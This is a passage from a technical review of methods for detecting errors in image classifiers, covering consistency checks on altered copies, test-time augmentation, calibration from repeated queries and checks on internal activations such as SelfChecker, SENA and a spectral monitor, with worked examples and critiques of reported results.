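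Whether a change counts as natural depends on the images. Bahat and Shakhnarovich tested changes one at a time, ranking predictions on the original images by the MSP of the altered images. The table gives their results on a scale from 0 (the worst possible ranking) to 1 (a perfect one). Where the paper also reports AUROC, it agrees with these scores. STL-10 is a set of photographs in 10 classes.

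| Change | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.681 | 0.858 | 0.887 |
| Left-right flip | 0.386 | 0.853 | 0.890 |
| Upward shift of 5 pixels | 0.674 | 0.810 | 0.896 |
| Rotation by 3° | 0.666 | 0.804 | 0.817 |
| Upside-down flip | 0.394 | 0.555 | 0.563 |
| Red and blue swapped | 0.673 | 0.634 | 0.779 |

Mirroring a picture of a cat doesn't change what it shows, but most digits are no longer digits when mirrored. On house numbers, a consistency check that uses mirroring ranks predictions worse than guessing would. Swapping colours, by contrast, has little effect on house numbers and a large effect on photographs.

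Training also affects how well these checks work. Networks are often trained on altered copies of images, which teaches them to ignore those alterations. Bahat and Shakhnarovich compared two STL-10 networks, one trained with flipped images and one without. Averaging the confidence over the original and its mirror image raised the score from 0.913 to 0.927 for the network trained without flips, but only from 0.917 to 0.920 for the other.

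The right strength for a change is just as hard to guess. Kalita and Singh measured how often each of six mild changes flipped the predictions of four convolutional networks.

| Change | CIFAR-10 | Small retinal scans |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 2° | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| Brightness × 1.1 | 2.8% | 3.7% |
| Contrast × 1.1 | 2.5% | 3.6% |
| Random noise | 6.1% | 21.9% |
| Slight blur | 9.1% | 14.9% |
| JPEG compression | 21.7% | 2.3% |

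On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression changed the pixels about half as much as the brightness adjustment did, yet it flipped nearly eight times as many predictions. The 2° rotation left the retinal scans unchanged. They are only 28 pixels wide, so the rotation moves each pixel by less than half a pixel horizontally and vertically, and rounding puts it back where it was. One of the six copies of each scan is therefore identical to the original, so the model's prediction on that copy automatically matches its prediction on the original.

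Someone also has to check that the changes preserve the right answer. Kalita and Singh used a vision-language model, which assigned the original class to all 360 altered images and 60 originals, but these were natural photographs, not retinal scans. For medical images, an expert's judgement is more convincing. In *Improving Calibration of Black-Box Radiology AI Using Test-Time Augmentation* (2026), a radiologist reviewed every change to the CT scans at three strengths. The changes included rotation, motion blur and noise, and one of the medium settings imitates a scan taken with half the radiation dose.

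### Label stability, confidence deviation and the consistency score

Kalita and Singh summarise the copies with three numbers. Let K be the number of copies, c the model's confidence on the original and cₖ its confidence on copy k, meaning the highest class probability in each case. Then

label stability S = (copies that keep the original label) / K

confidence deviation D = (1 / K) · Σₖ |c − cₖ|

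consistency score C = αS + (1 − α)(1 − D)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and they normally set it to 0.5. Suppose a classifier predicts pneumonia with confidence 0.90 and gives these answers on six altered copies:

| Change | Prediction | Confidence | Difference from 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | pneumonia | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Brightness | pneumonia | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Noise | pneumonia | 0.90 | 0.00 |
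| Contrast | pneumonia | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Blur | normal | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| JPEG | pneumonia | 0.75 | 0.15 |

Five of the six copies keep the label, so S = 5/6 = 0.833. The differences add up to 0.52, so D = 0.52 / 6 = 0.087. The consistency score is 0.5 × 0.833 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.087) = 0.873. Deciding whether that is low enough to refer the scan requires comparing it with the scores of other scans, because 0.873 is not the probability that the prediction is right.

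Confidence deviation can miss a change of label because it compares the highest probabilities even when they belong to different classes. If the blurred copy came out as "normal" with confidence 0.90, its difference would be 0, the same as if the prediction hadn't changed. The consistency score would then rise to 0.89, even though the model was more confident in the conflicting label. If all six copies switched to "normal" at 0.90, D would still be 0, and only label stability would reflect the change. Tracking the probability of the original class would avoid this, because the probability of pneumonia would have dropped from 0.90 to 0.10 or less.

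Label stability is coarse because six copies allow only seven possible values, and most predictions share the highest one. For one network on photographs of scenes, Kalita and Singh report a mean stability of 0.978, or about 0.13 flips per image. At least 86% of the images therefore had no flips, and label stability can't rank those images against each other. Confidence deviation breaks such ties, which is a good reason to combine the two measures.

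### Comparing whole output distributions

Another option is to compare all the class probabilities at once. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If p is the model's output for the original and q its output for the copy,

divergence = Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ / qₖ)

The divergence is 0 when the outputs are identical and grows as they move apart. The scan with logits of 2, 1 and 0 has probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If one copy gives 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the divergence is 0.009. If a second copy swaps the first two values, so that "normal" has 0.665, the divergence is 0.42. Confidence deviation would be 0 for the second copy, so it would miss a change that divergence detects. Divergence also detects small shifts that don't change the label.

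### Averaging the copies or measuring their disagreement

Test-time augmentation uses the same altered copies differently. It averages their class probabilities and takes the result as the prediction, the confidence, or both. Consider three scans that a two-class model first labels as pneumonia:

| Scan | Probability of pneumonia on six copies | Average | Label stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 on all six | 0.60 | 1 |
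| B | 0.85 on four, 0.10 on two | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.95 on all six | 0.95 | 1 |

The model's predictions vary only on B, but the average does not distinguish B from A. The model is also far more confident about C than about A, a difference that label stability does not measure.

Kimura (2024), in *Understanding Test-Time Augmentation*, shows how averaging and disagreement are related. For squared error, with fᵢ the output for copy i, f̄ their average and y the true value,

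(y − f̄)² = average of (y − fᵢ)² − average of (fᵢ − f̄)²

If the patient with scan B has pneumonia, y is 1. The copies' average squared error is 0.285, their disagreement is 0.125, and the squared error of the averaged prediction is the difference, 0.16. So for a given average error, averaging helps more when the copies disagree more, because their mistakes partly cancel, whereas consistency checks use the same disagreement as a warning.

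Kimura's result compares the averaged prediction with the predictions for the copies, not with the prediction for the original image. If the copies are harder to classify than the original, averaging can make the prediction worse. Test-time augmentation assumes that the model's average output over the copies is close to its output for the original. *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (2026) reports that this assumption fails systematically on small images of tissue, skin lesions and blood cells. Averaging can still do well as a confidence score. In one of Kalita and Singh's comparisons, it was the only method based on altered copies that beat MSP.

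### A detector trained on the classifier's errors

*Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*, the 2018 paper that Bahat and Shakhnarovich later revised, trains a second network to recognise the instability that accompanies errors, rather than using a fixed formula. The method makes five altered copies of each image: a left-right flip, a horizontal blur, a greyscale version, one with 30% more contrast and one with brightness changed by gamma correction. The classifier produces logits for the original and every copy.

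The method then sorts the original's logits from highest to lowest and puts each copy's logits in the same class order. Suppose the original gives 2, 1 and 0 for pneumonia, normal and lesion, and the blurred copy gives 1.2, 1.5 and 0.1. The copy's second number exceeds its first, which shows that the top class flipped from pneumonia to normal. Sorting removes the class names, so the detector can apply what it learns about one pair of classes to another. For STL-10, the method keeps the top five classes, which gives 6 × 5 = 30 numbers per image.

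These numbers go into a small network with two hidden layers, which learns from labelled examples to predict whether the classifier was right. The examples must be images that the classifier did not train on, because the classifier makes unusually few errors on its training data. The table shows the AUROC for a classifier with about 72% accuracy on STL-10.

| Altered copy used | Divergence alone | Trained detector |
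|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.813 |
| Flip | 0.809 | 0.834 |
| Gamma | 0.787 | 0.821 |
| Contrast | 0.798 | 0.824 |
| Blur | 0.797 | 0.825 |
| Greyscale | 0.708 | 0.822 |
| All five | – | 0.846 |

The divergence under a flip scored 0.809, barely better than MSP's 0.806. The full detector gained 0.040 over MSP, about 0.007 from training a detector on the original logits and the remaining 0.033 from the copies. Part of that gain over MSP comes from the labelled errors, which MSP doesn't use. The copies helped less on ImageNet, where they raised the detector's AUROC for errors in the top prediction from 0.866 to 0.875.

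The 2020 revision drops the trained detector. It averages the probability of the originally predicted class over the original and its copies, and uses labelled images only to choose a set of changes for each dataset. The AUROC improved on all of them:

| Dataset | MSP | Average over copies |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.930 | 0.941 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.868 | 0.881 |
| ImageNet | 0.862 | 0.873 |
| House numbers | 0.690 | 0.839 |

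The large gain on house numbers partly reflects a weak baseline, but it would matter in practice because the system could accept 56% of the images instead of 17% at an error rate of 1%. The changes chosen for this dataset include shifts of up to 14 pixels in images 32 pixels wide. When Bahat and Shakhnarovich also used the averaged output to pick the label, accuracy on house numbers fell from 89.6% to 76.6%, so changed copies that help detect errors can still make predictions worse.

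### Turning stability into calibrated confidence

Several methods convert the share of copies that keep their label into a probability. This is most useful when a commercial service returns only a label. Pitas and Arbel (2024), in *Just rotate it! Uncertainty estimation in closed-source models via multiple queries*, send the service several rotated or distorted copies. If a share s of them gets the original label,

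confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−a · Φ⁻¹(s)))

This formula reverses the earlier two-class example. Φ⁻¹(s) estimates the image's distance from the border in units of noise, and the rest of the formula converts that distance to a probability. The constant a comes from labelled images. With a = 1, a share of 0.9 becomes a confidence of 0.78. The table shows the results for rotated copies. Without these copies, the user would have to give every answer a confidence of 100%, which makes the AUROC 0.5.

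| Network and data | Copies | ECE without copies | ECE with copies | AUROC with copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 50 | 6.3% | 2.8% | 0.875 |
| MobileNet, CIFAR-100 | 10 | 24.1% | 4.7% | 0.811 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 2 | 14.7% | 12.8% | 0.608 |

These are large gains over having no confidence score, but they don't show that rotation beats softmax confidence when the model provides it. Elastic distortion gave ResNet50 a higher AUROC, 0.901, but lowered its accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%.

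Random pixel noise did worse than rotation, with an AUROC of 0.651 for ResNet50. Pitas and Arbel trace this to the network's last representation, where the same pixel noise moves some images much further than others, and asymmetrically, so the same share s can correspond to different distances from the border. They measured the shape of this movement on CIFAR-10 and used it to correct the formula for CIFAR-100. For MobileNet with pixel noise, the correction again improved calibration but worsened the ranking, with the ECE falling from 16.5% to 1.0% and the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.538.

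Jang, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Calibration Using Logits Transformations*, add random noise to the logits instead of altering the image. Their method, Hoki, uses labelled images to estimate two accuracies: α, the accuracy of the original predictions in cases where the noisy copy keeps the label, and β, the accuracy in cases where it switches. A new image whose label survives on a share γ of copies gets

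confidence = αγ + β(1 − γ)

For one ImageNet network, α was 0.855 and β was 0.527. A prediction that stays the same on every copy gets a confidence of 0.855, and one that stays the same on half of them gets 0.691. A single change is weak evidence of an error, because the original prediction was still right more than half the time when the prediction on a copy changed. Hoki then groups images by confidence and repeats the estimate within each group.

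Hoki had the lowest ECE on 8 of 15 combinations of network and dataset, including all four ImageNet networks. For the network above, the ECE was 0.5%, compared with 2.0% for temperature scaling and 4.9% without calibration. Jang and colleagues choose the noise that spreads the confidences out most, to avoid getting a low ECE merely by giving every prediction the same confidence. An earlier method from the same group, which altered the images themselves, took almost 20 hours to fit to this network, compared with 34 seconds for Hoki.

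Consistency Calibration, the method of Tao and colleagues, uses the share of copies given a label as the confidence in that label. If 690 of 1,000 copies are labelled "cat", the confidence in "cat" is 0.69. They first tested the method with altered images. On CIFAR-10, random crops and flips lowered the ECE, and mild colour changes lowered it further, but beyond a certain strength, colour changes reduced accuracy and sharply raised the ECE. In one example, a network classified a dog as a cat with confidence 0.997. Temperature scaling lowered this to 0.903, crops and flips lowered it to 0.690, and crops and flips combined with colour changes lowered it to 0.500.

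The standard version also adds noise to the logits, which takes much less compute, and uses labelled images to set the strength of the noise. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE).

| Network and data | Uncalibrated | Temperature scaling | Consistency Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 4.34% | 1.38% | 0.78% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 17.52% | 5.71% | 1.25% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 3.76% | 2.09% | 1.53% |
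| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 5.61% | 3.61% | 1.66% |

Averaging the copies' probabilities instead of counting their labels gave similar results. The method did worse on log loss, a penalty based on the probability given to the true class. Tao and colleagues attribute this to lower confidence in correct predictions. Counting labels probably also contributes, because a class assigned to none of the copies gets a probability of 0, and log loss is infinite if that class is the true one.

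Tao and colleagues also propose a new definition of calibration, under which a model is perfectly calibrated if its confidence equals its consistency. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out that they provide no way to measure this kind of calibration, although one could adapt existing measures by replacing correctness with consistency. Under this definition, a model that gives the same wrong answer to every copy with full confidence would be perfectly calibrated, so the ECE results are more informative because they compare confidence with accuracy.

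Adding noise to the logits can improve calibration, but it adds no information about errors beyond what the original logits contain. Unlike altering the image, it doesn't make the network process a new input. Apart from random variation, the share of noisy copies that keep the original label depends only on the original logits. With two classes and the same noise for every input, this share rises with the logit margin, so the AUROC is unchanged, as it is under temperature scaling.

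## How do checks inside the network work?

A classifier's intermediate layers can support one answer while its output gives another, and the output scores alone don't reveal the conflict. Researchers look for such conflicts in image and tabular classifiers with three comparisons, which have different requirements.

| What the check compares | Access needed | Training examples | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
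| The network's layers with each other | Activations at several layers | Needed to interpret each layer | Class labels |
| An input's representation with those of training examples | Activations at one or more layers | Needed, and some must be stored | Usually class labels |
| An input's representation with those of its perturbed copies | Activations at one or more layers | Not needed | Only to choose a threshold |

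All three need the network's activations, so a hospital can't run them on a commercial service that returns only a diagnosis or a set of probabilities.

### When the final layer loses the right answer

Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, attached six small classifiers to an image network to see what class each would predict from the intermediate layers. They placed them at the points where the network had done roughly 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of its computation. Each internal classifier condenses the activations at its layer and turns them into class probabilities. Kaya and colleagues could train these classifiers on labelled images without changing the original network's weights, so its predictions stayed the same.

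One of their networks classified 59% of the Tiny ImageNet test images correctly. For another 16%, the final answer was wrong but at least one internal classifier was right. These images made up about two fifths of the network's errors, and the share reached 50% in some of their tests. In one case, the first internal classifier correctly labelled a banana, but the final layer called it ice cream. Heatmaps suggested that the early classifier relied on the banana's overall shape and the final one on small details, such as its exposed tip.

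A check can't recover all of these errors, because picking the right internal answer requires knowing the true label. Early layers are also often wrong when the final layer is right. The percentages that Kaya and colleagues report imply that the first internal classifier gave a wrong label for about 38 of every 59 images that the full network got right. A check that flagged every disagreement would flag most of the correct predictions.

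Their confusion score measures the size of the disagreement instead. With pₖ the final probability of class k and pᵢₖ the probability from internal classifier i,

confusion = Σᵢ Σₖ |pₖ − pᵢₖ|

Suppose the final output for a scan is 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. One internal classifier gives 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, and another gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Their absolute differences from the final output add up to 0.8 and 0.2, so the confusion score is 1.0. Kaya and colleagues then rescale the score using its mean and standard deviation on the training images.

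On Tiny ImageNet, the rescaled score averaged −0.29 for correct predictions and 0.71 for wrong ones. Compared with the average correct prediction, only 5.5% of the errors had less confusion, whereas 24% had a higher MSP. These percentages favor confusion, but they don't establish that it detects errors better, because the average is a different cut-off for each score and may flag different numbers of correct predictions. The paper doesn't report an AUROC, which would settle which score is better.

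Disagreement between layers can also expose a network that someone has tampered with. Kaya and colleagues examined a CIFAR-10 network whose backdoor made it label almost any image with a small white square in the corner as a dog. The fourth internal classifier still labelled 87% of these images correctly, compared with 12% for the final layer.

### SelfChecker's vote among layers

Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, turned this observation into an alarm system called SelfChecker. It doesn't train a classifier at each layer. It compares each layer's activations with those of the training images and then checks whether the layers support the final prediction:

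1. For every combination of layer and class, SelfChecker estimates how densely the training images of that class fill each region of the layer's representation space. It uses kernel density estimation, which puts a small bell curve on each training example and averages the curves.
2. For a new image, it calculates the density of each class at each layer. The class with the highest density is the layer's inferred class.
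3. Some layers are misleading, so it selects a set of layers for each class the network can predict. It tries every possible combination on labelled validation images and keeps the one that gives the best alarms. A network with 20 layers has over a million combinations.
4. It raises an initial alarm if at least half of the selected layers infer a different class from the network's prediction.
5. A second, weighted vote looks for the most likely class and can cancel the alarm or add one that the first vote missed.

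Suppose a network predicts pneumonia, and SelfChecker has selected five layers for that prediction. The table gives invented densities for one scan.

| Layer | Pneumonia | Normal | Lesion | Inferred class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | normal |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | pneumonia |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | normal |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | normal |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | pneumonia |

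Only two of the five layers agree with the prediction, so SelfChecker raises an initial alarm. If it had selected only layers 2, 4 and 5, two of the three would have agreed and it would not have raised the alarm.

In the second vote, SelfChecker multiplies each class's share of the layers by a weight. The weight depends on how often validation images with the same prediction and the same first result really belonged to that class. If the weights are 0.6 for pneumonia and 0.3 for normal, and the same five layers vote again, pneumonia scores 2/5 × 0.6 = 0.24 and normal scores 3/5 × 0.3 = 0.18. Pneumonia wins, so SelfChecker cancels the alarm. With equal weights, normal would win, the alarm would stand, and SelfChecker would suggest "normal" as the alternative diagnosis.

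Xiao and colleagues tested SelfChecker on ten combinations of network and image dataset. On average it raised an alarm for 60.56% of the wrong predictions and 2.04% of the correct ones. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed errors and false alarms, was 68.07%. With TP the number of errors flagged, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of errors missed,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

They compared it with three other systems:

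| System | Wrong predictions flagged | Correct predictions flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 10.7% | 5.3% | 10.3% |
| ConfidNet | 54.3% | 4.0% | 59.3% |
| Dissector | 60.1% | 7.7% | 57.8% |
| SelfChecker | 60.6% | 2.0% | 68.1% |

Dissector, by Wang and colleagues, is the most similar to SelfChecker. It trains several sub-models on the network's internal layers, much like Kaya's internal classifiers, and uses their class probabilities to judge whether an input fits the final prediction. It weights the layers differently, and the weights can grow with depth. In this comparison, it caught almost as many errors as SelfChecker but raised nearly four times as many false alarms. Xiao and colleagues also found it laborious to set up because the sub-models have to be built by hand. ConfidNet is a second network trained to estimate the probability of the true class. SelfOracle is designed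 for video from self-driving cars, which explains its poor results on individual images.

SelfChecker beat three other error detectors, but Xiao and colleagues did not compare it with the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which the network already computes for every prediction. The results therefore don't show whether SelfChecker beats MSP. Xiao and colleagues consider softmax probabilities unreliable because 75% of one CIFAR-10 network's errors had an MSP above 0.7. But MSP can rank predictions well even when it is high for most errors, as Hendrycks and Gimpel found with handwritten digits.

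The second vote accounts for much of SelfChecker's low false-alarm rate. For a 20-layer network on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, it cut false alarms from 323 to 91, while the number of errors caught, out of 726, fell only from 402 to 376. Letting only selected layers vote also helped catch more errors. On another network for the same dataset, without the second vote, the selected layers caught 317 of 625 errors, compared with 209 when every layer voted.

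SelfChecker is better at spotting errors than at correcting them. Following its suggestions raised accuracy by about 0.14 percentage points on average on datasets with 10 classes and lowered it by about 0.65 points on CIFAR-100. A check took about 35 milliseconds per image, compared with about 1 millisecond for ConfidNet. In tests on two self-driving networks, it caught 99% and 93% of the abnormal steering predictions, but most of its alarms were false, so the F1 scores were 49.88% and 37.25%.

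### Distance from correctly classified examples

*SENA* (Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues, 2023) uses only one layer, the last before the output. For each class, it collects the representations of the training images and separates those that the network classified correctly from those it got wrong. It keeps the correctly classified examples in the densest regions, up to a tenth of the training set, and discards the rest. This saves memory and removes unusual examples that would blur the comparison.

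SENA then measures the distances between pairs of the kept examples, and the distances between the kept examples and the misclassified ones. These two sets of distances overlap, and SENA sets its threshold at the mean plus one standard deviation of the distances in the overlap. If the distances in the overlap have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, the threshold is 7. A new scan labelled as pneumonia would trigger an alarm if its average distance from the kept pneumonia examples were 7.5.

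The misclassified examples help SENA less than they might, because they are different errors from the ones the threshold has to catch. For pneumonia, they are pneumonia scans that the network gave some other label. In use, the pneumonia threshold applies to scans that the network *labels* as pneumonia, where the errors are scans of healthy patients or patients with other diseases.

Ferreira and colleagues scored SENA with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well the alarms match the errors. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for no relationship and −1 for alarms on exactly the wrong cases. With TN the number of correct predictions accepted,

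MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

In 16 tests on images from new classes, SENA had the highest MCC in eight, and Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around training representations, had the highest in the other eight. When a CIFAR-10 network was given images of house numbers, SENA scored 0.60 and MSP 0.33. In 16 tests on images altered by changes such as blur, rotation and higher contrast, SENA was best in only four and did worse than MSP in six.

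The thresholds put MSP at a disadvantage in these tests. Ferreira and colleagues set them using only the training images, on which the classifier makes few errors. This is realistic for a user with no other labelled data, but MCC depends on the threshold, so a low MCC can mean that a useful score had a bad threshold.

### How far a representation moves

Label stability misses any change that leaves the predicted class alone. Embedding drift can detect such changes because it measures how far the network's representation moves when the input changes slightly. For an input with representation h, and K altered copies with representations hₖ,

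drift = (1 / K) · Σₖ ‖h − hₖ‖

where ‖h − hₖ‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance. Kalita and Singh measure it at the last layer before the output, using the same six mild changes as for label stability. *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot* (2026) uses a similar distance at each of the four stages of a standard image network, which can show where in the network the disturbance grows.

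A large drift in a scan's representation doesn't necessarily change the prediction. Suppose the representation is (4, 1), and the classifier predicts pneumonia when the first coordinate is above 3.5. One altered copy of the scan moves to (4, 3) and another to (3, 1). The first copy moves twice as far, but only the second changes the prediction. The average drift of 1.5 includes both movements as signs of instability, even though the classifier doesn't use the second coordinate.

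In vision-language models, which answer questions about images, editing an image can move its representation a long way without changing the answer. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports that adding text on top of an image moved its representation by about 0.177 on average, while the average distance between unrelated images was 0.228. Shifting or rescaling the image moved its representation much less.

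Drift is easy to add if the user has access to the activations, since it needs no training and needs labels only to choose a threshold. However, Kalita and Singh found that it was no better than MSP at detecting errors on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. It has been more useful for detecting deliberately attacked images, though *Beyond False Stability* (2026) found that attacked images drift slightly less than normal ones when the added noise is weak.

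### Comparing neighbours across separate networks

Another way to test a representation is to train several networks and see whether they agree about an input. For ordinary classifiers, this means comparing their predictions. It is harder for encoders, which turn inputs into representations for use in many tasks, because they make no predictions to compare.

Comparing two encoders' representations directly doesn't work, because one representation space can be a rotated copy of the other. Every image then has different coordinates in the two spaces, yet a classifier trained on either can give the same answers. *Representation Reliability and Its Impact on Downstream Tasks* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proves that an input's coordinates can differ between encoders by any amount while the predictions built on them are identical.

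Their solution, neighbourhood consistency, is to compare which reference images lie closest to the input. Suppose the three nearest neighbours of a scan are images A, B and C in one encoder, and B, C and D in another. The encoders share two neighbours out of four different images, so their similarity is 2/4 = 0.5. With M encoders and Nᵢ the set of k nearest neighbours in encoder i,

neighbourhood consistency = (1 / M²) · Σ |Nᵢ ∩ Nⱼ| / |Nᵢ ∪ Nⱼ|

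where the sum covers every pair of encoders. Because the formula divides by M² and not by the number of pairs, ten encoders in perfect agreement score only 0.45. This doesn't affect the ranking.

A shared neighbour can serve as an anchor. If an input stays close to the same reference image in every encoder, and the classifiers built on all the encoders handle that image correctly, their outputs for the input must be similar. Park and colleagues prove a limit on how much those outputs can vary. But similar outputs can all be wrong. If a scan shows pneumonia and its shared neighbour is healthy, every classifier may confidently call the scan healthy.

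Park and colleagues tested the method with groups of ten encoders trained without class labels on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. For each pair of classes, they trained a classifier to tell the two apart, which makes 45 tasks for CIFAR-10. They then measured how well neighbourhood consistency predicted the average performance on each image across the tasks. Neighbourhood consistency was a better predictor than several scores from OOD detection, such as the distance to the nearest training images. It also worked with two distance measures, while some of the other scores became misleading when the measure changed.

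A hospital with one finished classifier would have to train several more networks to use this method. Neighbourhood consistency is also designed to estimate how useful a representation is across many tasks, so a low value is only indirect evidence that a particular diagnosis is wrong.

### An attempt to replicate the results

*Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* is the most thorough independent test of SelfChecker. In it, Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the published results of SelfChecker and a newer tool, DeepInfer, then compared both with a third, Prophecy.

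DeepInfer starts from a condition on the network's output and works backwards through the layers to find conditions the input should meet. It flags a prediction when the input violates too many of them. Prophecy trains a decision tree at each layer to recognise patterns of neuron values that accompany right and wrong predictions, then takes a majority vote.

SelfChecker's published code came with only one network, for CIFAR-10. On that network, Pinconschi and colleagues found that SelfChecker flagged 1,251 of 1,955 errors and 239 of 8,045 correct predictions. Its F1 score was 72.6%, almost the same as the 72.7% in the original paper.

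DeepInfer was harder to reproduce. It came with 29 networks for tabular data on bank customers, credit risk, house prices and diabetes. The results matched for house prices and diabetes but not for bank customers or credit risk. Some scripts lacked part of the code, others read precomputed values from files, and two of the networks were in each other's folders. The two tools also calculated their measures differently, partly because researchers disagree about whether a "positive" is a correct prediction or an error.

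DeepInfer couldn't process images, and SelfChecker's density estimation crashed on tabular data, so Pinconschi and colleagues modified both for the comparison. Prophecy ran on both kinds of data unchanged. The table gives the results. Times and memory are for the CIFAR-10 network, and the checking time covers all 10,000 test images.

| | SelfChecker | DeepInfer | Prophecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average MCC, tabular data | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
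| MCC, CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| Preparation time | 32 minutes | 56 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Checking time | 23 minutes | 29 seconds | 26 seconds |
| Peak memory | 40 GiB | 28 GiB | 4 GiB |

Prophecy did badly on CIFAR-10 because the network made few errors on its training images, so the decision trees had few to learn from. Balancing the right and wrong examples raised its MCC to 0.50.

Pinconschi and colleagues conclude that DeepInfer performed best on average, but their counts don't support this. The CIFAR-10 network makes 1,955 errors, while DeepInfer's detected and missed errors add up to 4,401. Swapping the columns for detected errors and false alarms corrects the totals for every network. DeepInfer would then have caught 1,492 of the errors but also flagged 3,938 correct predictions, nearly half of them, and its MCC on CIFAR-10 would fall from 0.63 to about 0.22.

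SelfChecker's counts on tabular data imply 538 errors for nearly all of the bank networks, although most of those networks make about 200. The original SelfChecker result on CIFAR-10 is still usable because its counts add up, but the ranking of the three tools can't be relied on. The replication study also attributes SelfChecker's F1 score of 68.07% to self-driving cars, but the original paper reports it as the average for image datasets.

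### The spectral monitor

A more recent detector treats the activations as signals, like sound. Arunan J (2026), in *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, reads them at five points in a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. At each point, the monitor calculates three kinds of features:

- the strength of different frequencies in the activations, from a short-time Fourier transform
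- the amount of variation at different scales, from a wavelet transform
- simple statistics, such as the mean and variance

A small recurrent network processes the features in order from early to late layers and estimates the probability of an error. Its labelled training examples start with ordinary errors and later include rotated, shifted, noisy and adversarial images.

The monitor is based on "spectral drift", the difference in frequency content between consecutive layers. Unlike embedding drift, it compares layers on one unaltered image. Arunan J expected spectral drift to be larger when the network is wrong. It was only slightly larger, averaging 6.99 for errors and 6.86 for correct predictions. The reported effect size is 0.16 standard deviations. If both groups follow a normal distribution, spectral drift alone would have an AUROC of about 0.55, barely better than guessing.

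The full monitor averaged 0.790 over three training runs, but the individual runs scored 0.909, 0.500 and 0.962, so one of them learned nothing useful. ODIN, the best of the seven baselines, scored 0.557, and MSP scored 0.505. The other five baselines were temperature scaling, energy, Mahalanobis distance, an ensemble of three networks, and averaging over passes with random parts of the network switched off.

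The baselines are even harder to believe. An MSP AUROC of 0.505 for a network with 94% accuracy suggests a mistake in the evaluation. MSP averaged 0.920 in Kalita and Singh's tests of 14 CIFAR-10 networks, and several other studies found similar values. The monitor's average would be well below a normal MSP score, and only its best run would be above it. The paper also draws both training and test errors from the validation set without describing how it kept them apart.

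Arunan J's own follow-up tests give little support to the spectral explanation. Removing the Fourier features raised the AUROC from 0.909 to 0.958, although the two versions trained for different lengths of time. Replacing the recurrent network with one that ignores the order of the layers lowered the AUROC only to 0.880. On a smaller network, ResNet-18, the monitor scored 0.519.

The monitor is better described as a learned error detector than as a consistency check. SelfChecker raises an alarm when specific layers disagree with the prediction, but this monitor can flag an image even when all the layers agree, if the image's activations resemble those of past errors. It is a kind of probe, a small classifier trained on a model's representations to predict whether the model's answer is right. Researchers also use such probes on the hidden states of language models.

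## Does consistency say anything that confidence does not?

When the test images are unaltered, checks that change the input mostly give the same information as the classifier's confidence. The most direct evidence comes from Kalita and Singh, whose consistency score combines label stability with confidence deviation. In every group of networks they tested, the score was worse on average than maximum softmax probability (MSP) at ranking right predictions above wrong ones. Averaging the outputs for altered copies of an image worked better than measuring how much those outputs disagree, and in one group it beat MSP.

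### The main test

Each image went through seven passes, one for the original and one for each of the six mild changes described earlier, such as a 2° rotation and JPEG compression. The images came from four datasets: CIFAR-10, STL-10, photographs of scenes in six classes, and small retinal scans with four possible diagnoses. Each run used 1,000 images for evaluation and another 1,000 for calibration.

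Kalita and Singh tested five groups of classifiers:

- four convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet and then frozen, with only a new final layer trained on each dataset
- three vision transformers adapted in the same way
- 14 convolutional networks trained from start to finish on CIFAR-10
- a mixed collection of 13 frozen networks, tested on CIFAR-10
- small ensembles, each made of five final layers on top of one frozen convolutional network

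With three random seeds for each combination, this makes 201 evaluations involving about 27 different networks. The evaluations are not independent, because the mixed collection includes the seven frozen networks from the first two groups and the ensembles reuse the frozen convolutional networks.

The main alternatives to consistency were scores from a single pass, including MSP, entropy, energy and the logit margin. The margin is especially important because it doesn't depend on the softmax. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, recommend margin-based scores because softmax scores are sensitive to the overall scale of the logits. Doubling every logit, a form of temperature scaling, can change how predictions rank by MSP but not how they rank by margin. The margin also helps determine whether a small change can flip a prediction.

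### When a prediction can flip

Suppose a classifier predicts class a, and after a small change to the image it predicts class b. Let z be the original logits, γ the original margin and Δ the change in the logits. Class a started at least γ ahead of class b, and b has now caught up or overtaken it:

zₐ − z_b ≥ γ

z_b + Δ_b ≥ zₐ + Δₐ

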